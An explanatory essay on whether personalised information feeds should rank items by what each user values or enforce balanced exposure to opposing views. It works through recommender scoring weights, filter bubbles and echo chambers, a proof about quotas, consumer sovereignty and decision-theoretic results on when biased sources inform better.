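# Should a personalised information feed maximise what its user values, or balance what the user sees?

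## How feeds select, and where the idea of balanced exposure came from

A personalised information feed is a list of posts, articles or videos that software picks and orders for one particular person. Social networks, video sites and news apps all use such feeds, and they now supply a good part of many people's information diet, which is everything a person reads, watches and hears over a period, seen as a selection from what was available. Nobody can read more than a small fraction of what is available, so something has to select, and people disagree about what the selection should aim at. Some think a feed should give each person whatever is most valuable to them by their own account, even if it all leans one way. Others think people should see a balanced range of opinion.

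The software that does the selecting is a recommender, a system that scores available items for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked list

Large platforms build their recommenders in much the same way. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the process through code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When a user opens the main timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts seem to match the user's interests. It discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. A model predicts how the user would respond to each remaining post, and a formula combines those predictions into one score. The software then sorts the posts by score and inserts advertisements. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender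 for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same sequence at LinkedIn.

The predictions are based on past behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, compares the method to an actuary's, since the recommender estimates what a user will do with a post from what similar users did with similar posts. In the description accompanying its newer code, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. Measured behaviour of this kind, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time, is usually called engagement.

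Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the scoring formula for Instagram's feed, setting aside some refinements. For a candidate post *c*,

s(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(c)

where pⱼ(c) is the model's prediction for action *j* (often the probability that the user will take it) and wⱼ is the weight that the platform attaches to that action. X uses the same form, and in August 2026 it published its working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian account of the release, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it elsewhere. Unwelcome reactions carry large negative weights, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post.

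These weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will act. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays the positive weights as points per action, as if each reply added five to a post's total. X's developers added a note to the code to correct that reading.

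Suppose Ana lives in a town that will soon vote on closing its high street to cars. The items her feed could show her include a video of councillors shouting at each other, a long article in which a cycling group argues for the closure, and a survey of shopkeepers about the trade they expect to lose. The weights below are X's, and the probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Council video | Cyclists' article | Shopkeepers' survey |
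|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.314** | **0.147** | **0.037** |

The video ranks well above the cyclists' article, although Ana is three times as likely to like the article. This is because she is more likely to reply to the video, and X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. If X weighted the two actions equally, the article would rank first on the same predictions, with a score of 0.102 to the video's 0.044.

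Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding what the reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes. X has changed its judgment of replies, cutting their weight from 13.5 in its 2023 code to 5 in 2026. But changing the weights may not achieve some aims, because a weighted sum lets more of one reaction make up for less of another at a fixed rate. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation and tried 2,083 sets of weights to find ones that reduced the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sites relative to posts linking to credible ones. About three-quarters of the sets increased that relative exposure. A rule that instead held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations did better than every set of weights. This result comes from a simulation and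 concerns the credibility of sources, not the range of views, but it suggests that giving a feed a new purpose may take more than changing the weights.

Platforms set the weights in their feeds to serve their own purposes. Instagram tunes its weights in live tests against a few headline metrics, and Chen and colleagues describe sessions and daily active users as the core measures of visiting and retention across Meta's apps. They also found that the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer likes things in general, so much of that prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

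After scoring posts, many feeds apply a step that engineers call diversity, which has little to do with balance of opinion. X marks down repeated posts by the same author, to as little as a quarter of their score, and separates posts that are too similar. *Recommended Selves* notes that such re-ranking typically serves long-term engagement, because people tire of a feed full of one account. The 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited included a label for each post's political leaning, with values such as left, right and neutral, which is roughly what a feed would need to balance them. However, no filter or ranking rule in the release used the label, and a comment in the code reserves it for tracking metrics.

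### What the score could aim at instead

Defenders of ranking by engagement often say it gives people what they want. This defence relies on revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices and actions. If Ana keeps replying to videos of council rows, an observer would infer that she wants to see them. But she may reply because the videos annoy her, and later regret the evening. Li and Gao cite an audit by Milli and colleagues which found that X's timeline amplified divisive content that users said they did not want.

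Alternatively, a feed could use stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Suppose Ana says she wants careful writing about street design, preferably by people who cycle, and no shouting. The feed would then put the cyclists' article first, remove the video, and move the shopkeepers' survey near the bottom or drop it. Some platforms already collect a little of this information. TikTok, for instance, has sliders that let users ask for more or less of a topic such as current affairs or humour.

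*Bonsai* (2025) goes much further. In that system, a language model compares each post with the user's stated preferences, decides whether to include it, and gives it a priority. The system then ranks the posts separately on several dimensions, such as relevance, recency and popularity, gives each post points for its place in each ranking, and adds up the points using weights the user has set. Users therefore make the judgment that X and Instagram make for their users. This comes close to a stated-utility feed, which ranks posts by a score built from what the user says they value and has no separate requirement of balance.

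Ana's answer on Tuesday evening might still change if she knew more. A considered preference is what a person would want after reflection with adequate information. Suppose the cyclists took their sales figures from a city with far better buses. If Ana knew that, she might well want to read the shopkeepers' survey. But reflection need not make her want both sides, and she might still prefer to read only the article. Neither clicks nor questionnaire answers record a considered preference, so somebody has to estimate it.

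The proposal that comes closest to this target is "recommender systems for self-actualisation", which *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues, 2025) takes up from earlier work by Knijnenburg and colleagues. These systems would help users explore and understand their own tastes, partly by offering deliberately imperfect lists such as "Things we think you will hate". This would give people material for reflection, but it would not provide the system with data on what they conclude.

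Each of these targets differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person, though people who argue for each one usually assume some connection. The feed can also change the targets. If months of seeing council rows gave Ana a real appetite for them, both her clicks and her stated wishes would reflect the new appetite. This would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that is caused by what the feed shows them.

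### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The idea of selecting information for each reader is older than feeds. In his book *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "the Daily Me" for a virtual newspaper tailored to an individual's tastes. The lab already had a project of this kind, called Fishwrap. Negroponte saw personal selection as a benefit to the reader.

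Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, used the same phrase as a warning in *Republic.com* (2001). He feared that readers who could screen out whatever they disliked would hear mostly from people who agreed with them. He also feared that like-minded groups would then talk themselves into more extreme positions, an effect known as group polarisation, and that this would harm democratic life. Later studies of such fears often measure something slightly different, affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

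In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser shifted the blame from the reader to the software. His examples came largely from search engines. When two people searched Google for "BP", one received investment news about the oil company and the other received news of its Deepwater Horizon spill. Neither had asked for tailored results or could see that they were tailored. Pariser called this "invisible autopropaganda". His examples were anecdotes, and when the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five acquaintances of differing politics run the same searches that year, their results hardly differed.

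The two books are often cited together, but a stated-utility feed would address much of Pariser's complaint and none of Sunstein's. Readers would choose the criteria and know what they are, which Pariser found lacking in personalised feeds, but the result would still be the Daily Me that Sunstein criticised.

"Filter bubble" has since become a loose term, and researchers have tried to make it measurable. Strecker and colleagues follow Michiels and colleagues in defining a technological filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, in any dimension, resulting from the choices of anyone with a stake in them. A feed that drops celebrity gossip at the user's request might therefore count as a bubble, even though a feed that was narrow from the start and stayed so would not. Strecker and colleagues accept that bubbles are "not problematic per se", and note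 that some people want one as protection, for example against hate speech. They worry instead about users losing common ground with others.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, draws a more useful distinction for judging one-sided feeds. An epistemic bubble is an information environment from which relevant voices are missing. It can form without an algorithm and without anyone intending it. If Ana chose her friends because she likes them, and most of them cycle, she may never hear from a shopkeeper. A bubble can leave someone badly informed even when every source in it is reliable. Nguyen imagines a person whose network is made up of excellent professors of aesthetics, and who learns everything about new opera but misses the country's slide into fascism.

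The word "relevant" matters in this definition because all selection leaves things out. A one-sided selection of information counts as an epistemic bubble only if what it omits bears on what the person needs to know. Nguyen identifies false confidence as a second problem. Someone who chooses advisers because they all believe in the Paleo diet should draw very little assurance from their agreement about it, since the method of choosing them guaranteed that agreement, but people easily forget to discount it.

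An echo chamber is an information environment whose members are led to distrust outside voices. In Nguyen's full account, members must also share a core set of beliefs, including beliefs that support the distrust. Ana would be in one if her cycling group had taught her that the shopkeepers' association lies on behalf of the motor trade. The survey could then reach her without changing her mind, or it could confirm what the group had told her to expect. Nguyen concludes that exposure to missing evidence can burst an epistemic bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Showing people the other side is therefore at best a remedy for epistemic bubbles.

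### The question

The balanced-exposure norm is a rule or ideal that people should be shown a range of viewpoints whether or not they ask for it. It grew out of the fears of narrow exposure that Sunstein and Pariser made famous, but those fears alone do not settle how many views a feed should show, or which. European law does not settle this either, because the duties that the EU's Digital Services Act places on the largest platforms do not prescribe a mix of opinions. As Bekavac and Mayer describe it, the Act requires these platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters, offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, and assess and mitigate risks to matters such as civic discourse.

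The two positions differ on whether a feed should show coverage from across the political spectrum to readers who do not want it. Readers who do want it can use services such as Ground News and AllSides, which gather such coverage, or ask a stated-utility feed for it.

Much of the criticism of feeds is aimed at engagement ranking, which differs from both stated-utility and balanced feeds. Strecker and colleagues object that current feeds reward sensational posts designed to provoke a reaction, and a defender of stated-utility feeds can make the same objection. In Ana's case, the engagement score put the council video on top, though she did not ask for it and it adds nothing to the range of views she meets. The dispute is over whether her feed should show her the shopkeepers' survey even though she has said she would rather not see it.

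## The argument for giving each person the most valuable selection

Someone who thinks Ana's feed may leave out the shopkeepers' survey can defend that view with a short argument. No single author sets it out in full, but its steps turn up separately in economics and in writing about recommenders. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Attention is scarce, so every feed leaves out nearly everything.
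2. Items differ in how valuable they are to a given person.
3. That person is the best authority on how valuable they are.
4. Where variety is valuable to that person, its value already counts in the score.
5. So a separate balance rule can only leave the score equal or lower it.
6. A feed should aim at what is valuable to its user, and at nothing else.
7. A feed should therefore have no separate balance rule.

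The fifth step is mathematical, and the seventh is the conclusion. Writers often leave out the sixth, but the conclusion depends on it, because a rule that is slightly worse for Ana might still be right if it helps her neighbours enough.

Few people dispute the first two premises, and a balanced feed would leave out just as much as a one-sided one. Scarcity matters to the argument because a feed with a fixed number of places can include the survey only by dropping something else. The survey therefore has to do Ana more good than the item it replaces, not just some good.

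### Why a quota cannot raise the score

Suppose a feed has *k* places to fill from a pool of candidate items, and v(i) is the value of item *i* to the user. The feed looks for the set *S* of *k* items with the highest total value:

V(S) = Σ v(i), summed over the items *i* in *S*

Because the total is a plain sum, the feed can find the best set by sorting the items by value and taking the top *k*. A balance rule might require at least *q* of the *k* items to come from the opposing side. Such a rule only removes options, so the best set that remains cannot have a higher total than the original best set. If the original set already has at least *q* opposing items, the rule changes nothing. Otherwise, the total falls, unless a set that meets the rule has the same total.

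Suppose Ana favours closing the high street, and her feed has five places. She rates five items on her side at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. She also rates three opposing items: an essay by a cyclist who expects the scheme to fail (9), the shopkeepers' survey (6) and a motoring group's leaflet (3).

| Rule | Same-side items | Opposing items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 9 | **43** |
| At least two opposing | 10, 9, 8 | 9, 6 | **42** |
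| At least three opposing | 10, 9 | 9, 6, 3 | **37** |
| No opposing items allowed | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | none | **40** |

With no rule, Ana's feed includes the sceptical cyclist, because that essay is one of the five best items in the pool. A quota of two replaces an item worth 7 with the survey, which lowers the feed's total value by 1. A quota of three also replaces an item worth 8 with the leaflet, which lowers the total by another 5. The last row shows that the same reasoning counts against a rule that excludes the other side. The argument supports whatever mix the values produce, and how one-sided that mix is depends on Ana's tastes and on how good the opposing items are.

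Researchers have written rules of this kind into software. *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) gives an example in which at least 25% of the articles a Republican receives must lean Democratic, and the system personalises freely within that limit. On a list of five, 25% rounds up to two items, which would lower Ana's total by 1 point out of 43. A supporter of the balanced-exposure norm can therefore accept the mathematics and answer that the loss is small.

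*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2018) describes a prototype that sets upper and lower limits on each type of content but can let readers control the balance themselves. Limits that Ana sets are part of what she wants from her feed, so they are consistent with the argument for giving her the most valuable selection.

### When items are worth more together than apart

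Adding up values assumes that an item is worth the same whatever else is on the list. Suppose instead that the survey lets Ana check the sales figures in the cyclists' article, which she rates at 10, and that reading both is worth 19 to her rather than 16. The list with two opposing items is then worth 45, more than the list worth 43. A quota of two opposing items would not reduce the value she gets, because the best list already meets it.

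The proof still holds after this change, because it depends only on the rule removing options and not on how anyone computes the total. But sorting no longer finds the most valuable list, because a recommender that scores items one at a time still gives the survey a 6 and produces the list worth 43. A quota of two would lower the score the recommender calculates from 43 to 42 but raise the value Ana gets from 43 to 45. So a balance rule can help a user when the feed's score is incomplete, and the fourth premise amounts to a claim that the score is complete.

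Some items are worth less together than apart, so a varied selection can be worth more. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, discuss an example from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, in which a user watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30%. A list that maximises the sum of the films' individual values contains only romances, because each romance is more likely to suit the user than an action film. But the user will watch only one film tonight, so the list's value depends on its best film, and adding a tenth romance to nine others increases that value only a little.

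In one model, a user wants a romance on 70% of nights and an action film on the other 30%, and the values of films within the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution. If the average film in that genre is worth 1, the *n*th romance on the list adds 0.7/*n* to the expected value of the best film, and the *n*th action film adds 0.3/*n*. The most valuable list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films, because the seventh romance and the third action film each add 0.1, and an eighth romance or a fourth action film would add less. This 70/30 split comes entirely from the user's habits, with no rule requiring it.

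The split also depends on how film values vary. If they are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the best long list is closer to 60/40. If a few films are far better than the rest, more than 70% of the best long list is romance. No single ratio is right in general, which is a problem for setting a fixed quota.

A news feed differs from this case because Ana may well read all five items. Variety then adds value only by avoiding repetition, since a fourth article making the same points for the closure teaches her less than the first did. The model also gives each category places in proportion to how likely the user is to want it, or to some power of that likelihood, so it would give very few places to views that Ana would almost never want.

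Existing feeds do not always count variety in this way. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how builders of real recommenders added diversity, well-being and factual accuracy to their systems, typically by training classifiers on human-labelled examples. A defender of the argument can reply that an incomplete score should be improved, not replaced with a quota. A score can weigh the survey against the item it would displace, whereas a quota requires two opposing items even on a day when only one is any good. However, the roughly 1,700 candidate posts that X gathers for a user make about 1.4 million pairs, and estimating the combined value of each pair is so hard that a crude rule might work better than a poor estimate.

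Choosing the best list for Ana every evening does not necessarily give her the best year. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) treat the recommender as part of a loop, in which the feed influences users and creators, and their behaviour influences the next feed. They argue that fairness, which for them includes keeping users' exposure from narrowing and creators' attention from concentrating, may reduce engagement in the short run and still improve the system's performance in the long run. If shopkeepers stop posting because nobody sees their posts, Ana loses later items that she would have rated highly. A feed that planned for the whole year would avoid this mistake without a quota, but De Pasquale and colleagues describe long-term planning methods as largely experimental.

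The proof also covers one user's feed while everybody else's stays the same. Sunstein (2001) observes in *Democracy and the Internet* that people value some things, such as a presidential debate, partly because others are watching too. Suppose a local debate on the closure is worth 5 to Ana if she alone watches it and 9 if her neighbours also do. Her feed leaves it out because its least valuable item is worth 7, and the feeds of neighbours with similar values leave it out too. Putting the debate in every feed would raise each person's total from 43 to 45. This supports showing people some of the same items, which is a different aim from showing each of them opposing views.

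### Consumer sovereignty and choices that software makes

Economists call the third premise consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. The term can also mean that consumers' demand should determine what producers make. William Harold Hutt, who brought the term into use in the 1930s, was mainly concerned with this second meaning, but an argument about feeds depends on the first.

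The economist Abba Lerner explained its appeal in 1972 by recalling a teacher who answered his request for something with "You do not want that." Lerner would have been less upset to hear that it was unavailable, or even that it was wicked to want it. Showing Ana the survey because she "really" wants it invites the same resentment, while showing it to her for her neighbours' sake at least does not contradict her about what she wants.

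Some evidence suggests that people judge well for themselves. Joel Waldfogel, another economist, found that people valued their own purchases about 18% more than gifts from friends and family, who presumably knew them better than a platform does. But Ana cannot tell what an article will teach her until she has read it, whereas a shopper can usually inspect a jumper before buying it. She is a good judge of how much time she has and which questions puzzle her, but a weaker judge of what she is missing. Whether writers who share her leanings can inform her well is a separate question.

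Fish and Gal (2021), in *Echo Chambers and Competition Law*, ask whether people should respect choices that algorithms make for users. They argue that intervening to expose users to diverse ideas need not conflict with the goals of competition law, even though they describe that law as resting on ideals of consumer sovereignty, autonomy and choice, which might seem to protect a feed that caters to its users' tastes. But they doubt that competition law is the right tool. It can protect the variety of content on the market, but they think it is much harder to use it to protect the variety that people see, and suggest that other mechanisms may do this better.

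One reason to treat a user's own choices differently from those a model makes for her is that the model can be wrong about her without her noticing. Restoring a survey that Ana told her feed to drop overrides her decision, but if a model dropped it because similar users skipped similar posts, restoring it overrides only a prediction, and Ana might be glad to see it. A defender can answer that Ana also makes a choice when she lets the software choose for her, as a diner does when asking the waiter to pick. That is a fair answer if the user knows what the software is designed to maximise and can take the choice back. A stated-utility feed meets these conditions better than an engagement feed, though it still has to predict how Ana's general wishes apply to each post.

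### What its defenders have defended

In the blog post *The Filter Bubble is Silly and you Can't Guess What Happened Next*, the engineer Erik Bernhardsson (2014) argues that a recommender system should respect the user's intent and "serve whatever you ask for". A person who orders Indian food should get Indian food. Bernhardsson allows two exceptions, for a system that predicts badly and for one with its own agenda, like a chef who puts crack in the food to bring customers back. Bernhardsson argues that competition should deal with such chefs, because diners will eventually find a better restaurant.

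Bernhardsson defends the user's authority here and also claims that sensible systems optimise for long-term happiness. These aims can conflict, since what people ask for does not always make them happy in the long run. The post does not discuss quotas, and Bernhardsson never says that a feed must ignore everyone except its user. The appeal to competition is weaker for feeds than for restaurants, because a diner can compare two meals but Ana rarely learns what another feed would have shown her.

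*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 essay by Vendrov and Nixon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, sets a more demanding target. It argues that recommenders should serve a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what the user would want to do with more information and more time to deliberate. This is close to a considered preference. In one of its examples, users receive a monthly summary of the time they spent on politics, sport, entertainment and education, and say how they would prefer to divide it. The software then steers towards that division.

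On this version, the person still has authority, but what counts is what Ana would want after reflection rather than what she wants in the moment. This allows more room for balance than Bernhardsson's version. If Ana would want the survey once she knew the weakness in the cyclists' sales figures, such a feed should show it to her, whatever she said when she set it up.

Vendrov and Nixon also consider more than the user's good. They hope that better feeds would help social stability, and they worry about side effects of their own proposals. A feed that filters out whatever makes its user angry might hide political positions that tend to provoke anger, even when events fully justify that anger. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter imagined people asking a plain-language feed for examples of how terrible the other side is, and becoming far more polarised as a result.

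Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the research organisation labels a rough research note, describes feeds that people would find engaging at the time and still be happy to have viewed weeks later. The software would combine users' later ratings with what naturally attracts them and with occasional interviews. It would also take requests, such as "I'm looking to be challenged today" or a wish to connect with people who see things differently. In this design, as in the fourth premise, the feed includes variety because the user values it.

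Forethought supports the sixth premise cautiously. It warns that people "can make endorsed decisions that are bad for the world", but leans towards the view that things go better when people generally make decisions that are better by their own lights. Evidence could overturn this prediction, which is much weaker than the claim that only value to the user matters. Neither Forethought nor the other two defenders argue that a feed should never have a balance rule.

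### Which objections meet which premises

Some of the premises are about facts and others are about what feeds ought to do, so different kinds of objection bear on them.

| Premise or step | Kind | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is scarce | Empirical | A link to the other side takes up far less attention than an article |
| Items differ in value to a person | Empirical | Nobody can measure the differences reliably |
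| The person is the best authority | Empirical and moral | People misjudge what is good for them, and feeds can change what they want |
| The score already counts variety | Empirical | The score rates items separately and misses what they are worth together |
| A balance rule cannot raise the score | Mathematical | The proof is sound, but covers only one user's score |
| Only the user's value matters | Moral | Other people have a stake in what a citizen knows |

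The third premise combines the claim that people usually judge their own good correctly with the claim that their judgment should prevail even when they are wrong. Waldfogel's gifts are relevant to the first claim, and Lerner's teacher is relevant to the second. Someone could accept that Ana is mistaken about the survey and still think that her judgment should prevail.

The objection to the sixth premise comes mainly from Sunstein, who calls consumer sovereignty a worthy ideal for many purposes but expects it to cause serious problems in communications. The press critic Jay Rosen agrees, and in *Democratic Time* he treats consumer sovereignty and political sovereignty as rivals for people's time and for legitimacy. Lerner's own statement of the ideal leaves room for this objection, since under it people get what they prefer only where this requires no extra sacrifice from anybody else.

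Economists can restate Sunstein's concern as a market failure. What one person learns can benefit others, so people left to themselves will take in too little information. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, published a review of one of Sunstein's later books that sets out this argument. The reviewer doubts that this matters much in practice, because one person's ignorance does not stop anyone else from looking things up. That reply works for facts that people can pass on, but less well for votes, because Ana will vote based on what she herself knows.

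Objections to the third and sixth premises can both lead to a balance rule, but the rules would differ. Someone who thinks Ana misjudges her own interests has to show that the survey would do her good, and has no reason to keep such items in her feed once she understands the shopkeepers' case. Someone concerned for her neighbours may want her to see the survey even if she gains nothing from it. That person might also care less about what Ana reads, since her mind is nearly made up, than about what undecided voters in the town read.

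## When a one-sided source informs better than a balanced one

In the argument for giving each person the most valuable selection, Ana rated the shopkeepers' survey at 6 before reading it, so her rating was a guess about what the survey would do for her. When a person has a choice to make, such as how to vote, decision theory can make this guess more precise by valuing information according to how much it improves the choice. By this measure, a source that shares Ana's leaning can be worth more to her than a balanced one, but only if it sometimes reports that her side is wrong.

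### What information is worth

A rational person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. In Good's setting, a person picks an act *a* without knowing which hypothesis *h* is true, and receives utility u(a, h). Someone who chooses straight away can expect

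maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h)

Someone who first observes a result *e* can pick the best act for that result, and can expect

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h)

where P(h, e) is the probability that *h* is true and the result is *e*. The second amount cannot be smaller, because a person who picks an act for each result is free to pick the same act every time. The two amounts are equal if one act is best whatever the result. So evidence that could not change a choice is worth nothing to that choice, however accurate it is.

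This theorem seems to favour balance only when evidence is free, because Ana then cannot expect to lose by reading the survey. The survey, however, takes up ten minutes of her time and a place in her feed. Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to the theorem involves evidence that is not really free. The theorem also assumes that people hold exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, who probably include most readers of local news.

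If Ana has room for only one of two sources, which is better usually depends on the reader. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision only if adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second. In most pairs, neither source can reproduce the other this way.

### A like-minded outlet that can change Ana's mind

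Suppose Ana is 80% sure that closing the high street to cars (policy A) would be better for the town than keeping it open (policy B). She will vote for the policy she thinks is more likely to be better. A local outlet studies the evidence and publishes only a verdict, for A or for B. The evidence is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The mean is 0.75 if A is better and −0.75 if B is better.

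A balanced outlet reports for A when the number is above zero and for B when it is below. It is right 77% of the time, whichever policy is better. If it reports for B, Bayes' rule gives Ana's new confidence in A:

P(A | report for B) = (0.8 × 0.23) / (0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.77) ≈ 0.54

She still thinks A is more likely to be better, so she votes for it. A report favouring A would not change her vote either, so the balanced outlet does not help her decide.

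An A-leaning outlet requires stronger evidence to report for B. If it reports for B only when the number is below −0.9, it does so in 44% of cases where B is better and in 5% of cases where A is better. Such a report lowers Ana's confidence in A to 31%, and she changes her vote. In 1,000 decisions like this one, A would be better in 800 and B in 200. The outlet would report for B in 40 of the 800 and 88 of the 200, so Ana would lose 40 correct votes and gain 88. Her share of correct votes would rise from 80% to about 85%.

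The table adds some other outlets, and a neighbour who starts out undecided, at 50%.

| Outlet | Reports for B when B is better | Reports for B when A is better | Ana's confidence in A after a report for B | Ana's correct votes | Undecided neighbour's correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 80% | 50% |
| Balanced | 77% | 23% | 54% | 80% | **77%** |
| A-leaning | 44% | 5% | 31% | **85%** | 70% |
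| Strongly A-leaning (below −2) | 11% | 0.3% | 10% | 82% | 55% |
| B-leaning (below 0.9) | 95% | 56% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Never reports for B | 0% | 0% | – | 80% | 50% |

In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert worked out the general argument using a model of leaders and their advisers. In the model, a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek advice that leans towards what they already favour. Calvert points out that this result does not depend on biased advice being easier to get or more pleasant to hear. Myers applies it to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), and explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. If even the cycling group's newsletter opposed the closure, Ana would have good reason to think again.

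The advantage depends on the reader. The balanced outlet serves the undecided neighbour better, and someone about 65% sure of A would find the two outlets equally useful. The advantage also depends on how much the outlets publish. If the balanced outlet printed the number, Ana could apply her own threshold and would also vote correctly about 85% of the time. A balanced article that gives its evidence in detail can therefore help her as much as a like-minded verdict.

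Ana learns nothing from an outlet that never reports for B, because it would give her the same verdict whichever policy was better. Everything she learns from the A-leaning outlet comes from the 13% of its verdicts that go against its own side. A feed that picked sources by their leaning would still show her these verdicts, but one that picked individual items by their leaning would remove them, so that for her an honest A-leaning outlet would become one that never reports for B. The essay by a cyclist who expects the scheme to fail, which Ana rated at 9, is an example of an item that goes against its own side.

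Calvert's advantage also shrinks if Ana has time for two verdicts based on separate evidence. Two A-leaning outlets would bring her to 86% correct votes, and so would one outlet leaning each way, which is how people often picture balance. Two balanced outlets would bring her to 88%, because when both favour B, her confidence in A falls to 26% and she changes her vote. So the example favours a like-minded source for someone who will hear only one verdict, and balanced sources for someone who will hear two.

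These figures assume that an outlet's reporting doesn't depend on which other outlets Ana reads. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study advisers who may misreport what they know. In their model, a leader can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to consult only that adviser, because dropping the aligned one keeps the better-informed one truthful.

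### How good advice can entrench a mistake

In *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004), the economist Wing Suen accepts that people gain from like-minded advisers, but notes that the coarse information these advisers supply is likely to reinforce what a person already believes. In the example, the A-leaning outlet reports for A 87% of the time, and such a report makes Ana 87% sure, up from 80%.

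Ana's neighbour Ben is 80% sure of B and reads a B-leaning outlet that mirrors hers. About half the time, the evidence falls between −0.9 and 0.9, so each outlet backs its own side. Ana and Ben then each become surer of their own side, although their outlets studied the same evidence and neither reader reasoned badly.

Suen adds that the bias can become permanent if information takes effort to get. After a second report for A, based on fresh evidence, Ana is 92% sure that A is better. A report for B from the same outlet would lower that only to 56%, which is too little to change her vote. An outlet that leaned further towards A could still change it, but would raise her chance of voting correctly by less than one percentage point. If reading takes any effort, she may sensibly stop. When B is better, the outlet's first two reports are both for A 31% of the time, and Ana then stops reading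 while more than 90% sure of the wrong policy.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about what a person can expect before the reports arrive. Ana was right to expect the outlet to help her, and across many decisions it would. But if a feed kept choosing the best single source for her current beliefs, it would sometimes leave her confident and wrong, and she would see no reason to keep looking.

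### Philosophers who defend some bubbles

Calvert and Suen assume that an outlet's verdicts carry real information. Several philosophers argue that whether sources carry real information matters far more than whether they agree with one another. Napolitano notes in *Echo Chambers* that many of these philosophers use "echo chamber" for any closed circle of like-minded sources. Some of their arguments therefore apply equally to epistemic bubbles, where opposing voices are merely absent.

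The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2021) argues in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* that relying on a single source is not a fault in itself. When people complain that Donald Trump made an echo chamber for himself by watching only Fox News and similar channels, Lackey thinks the problem is that the channels are unreliable. Ranalli and Malcom (2023) disagree with Lackey in *What's so bad about echo chambers?*. They quote an earlier piece in which Lackey asks what the reader of an article on climate change and wildlife would gain from a button that reveals a denier's view. Lackey also thinks that agreement inside a bubble can add support for a claim. If 200 people share a *Guardian* report, and each has checked it against what they already know and takes responsibility for it, their agreement adds support that 200 copies of the newspaper would not.

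Jeremy Fantl stresses that people who respond more readily to counterevidence are also easier to mislead, and concludes that people should want to live in echo chambers that tend towards the truth. Benjamin Elzinga lists factors that determine whether an echo chamber tends towards the truth, including its members' biases, the rhetoric they hear and the algorithms that select their news.

Other defences of echo chambers concern how the people inside them reason. Endre Begby argues that people can rationally treat those who share their views on important matters as being as reliable as themselves. Each new agreement then raises their trust in one another and their confidence in their views, until outsiders' judgments may seem less reliable than chance. Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, similarly argues that people in echo chambers respond reasonably to the evidence they have,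 including evidence about whom to trust. Levy would therefore improve the information that enters echo chambers rather than break them up. Both writers defend the reasoning of the people inside, which may still lead to false beliefs if their evidence is misleading.

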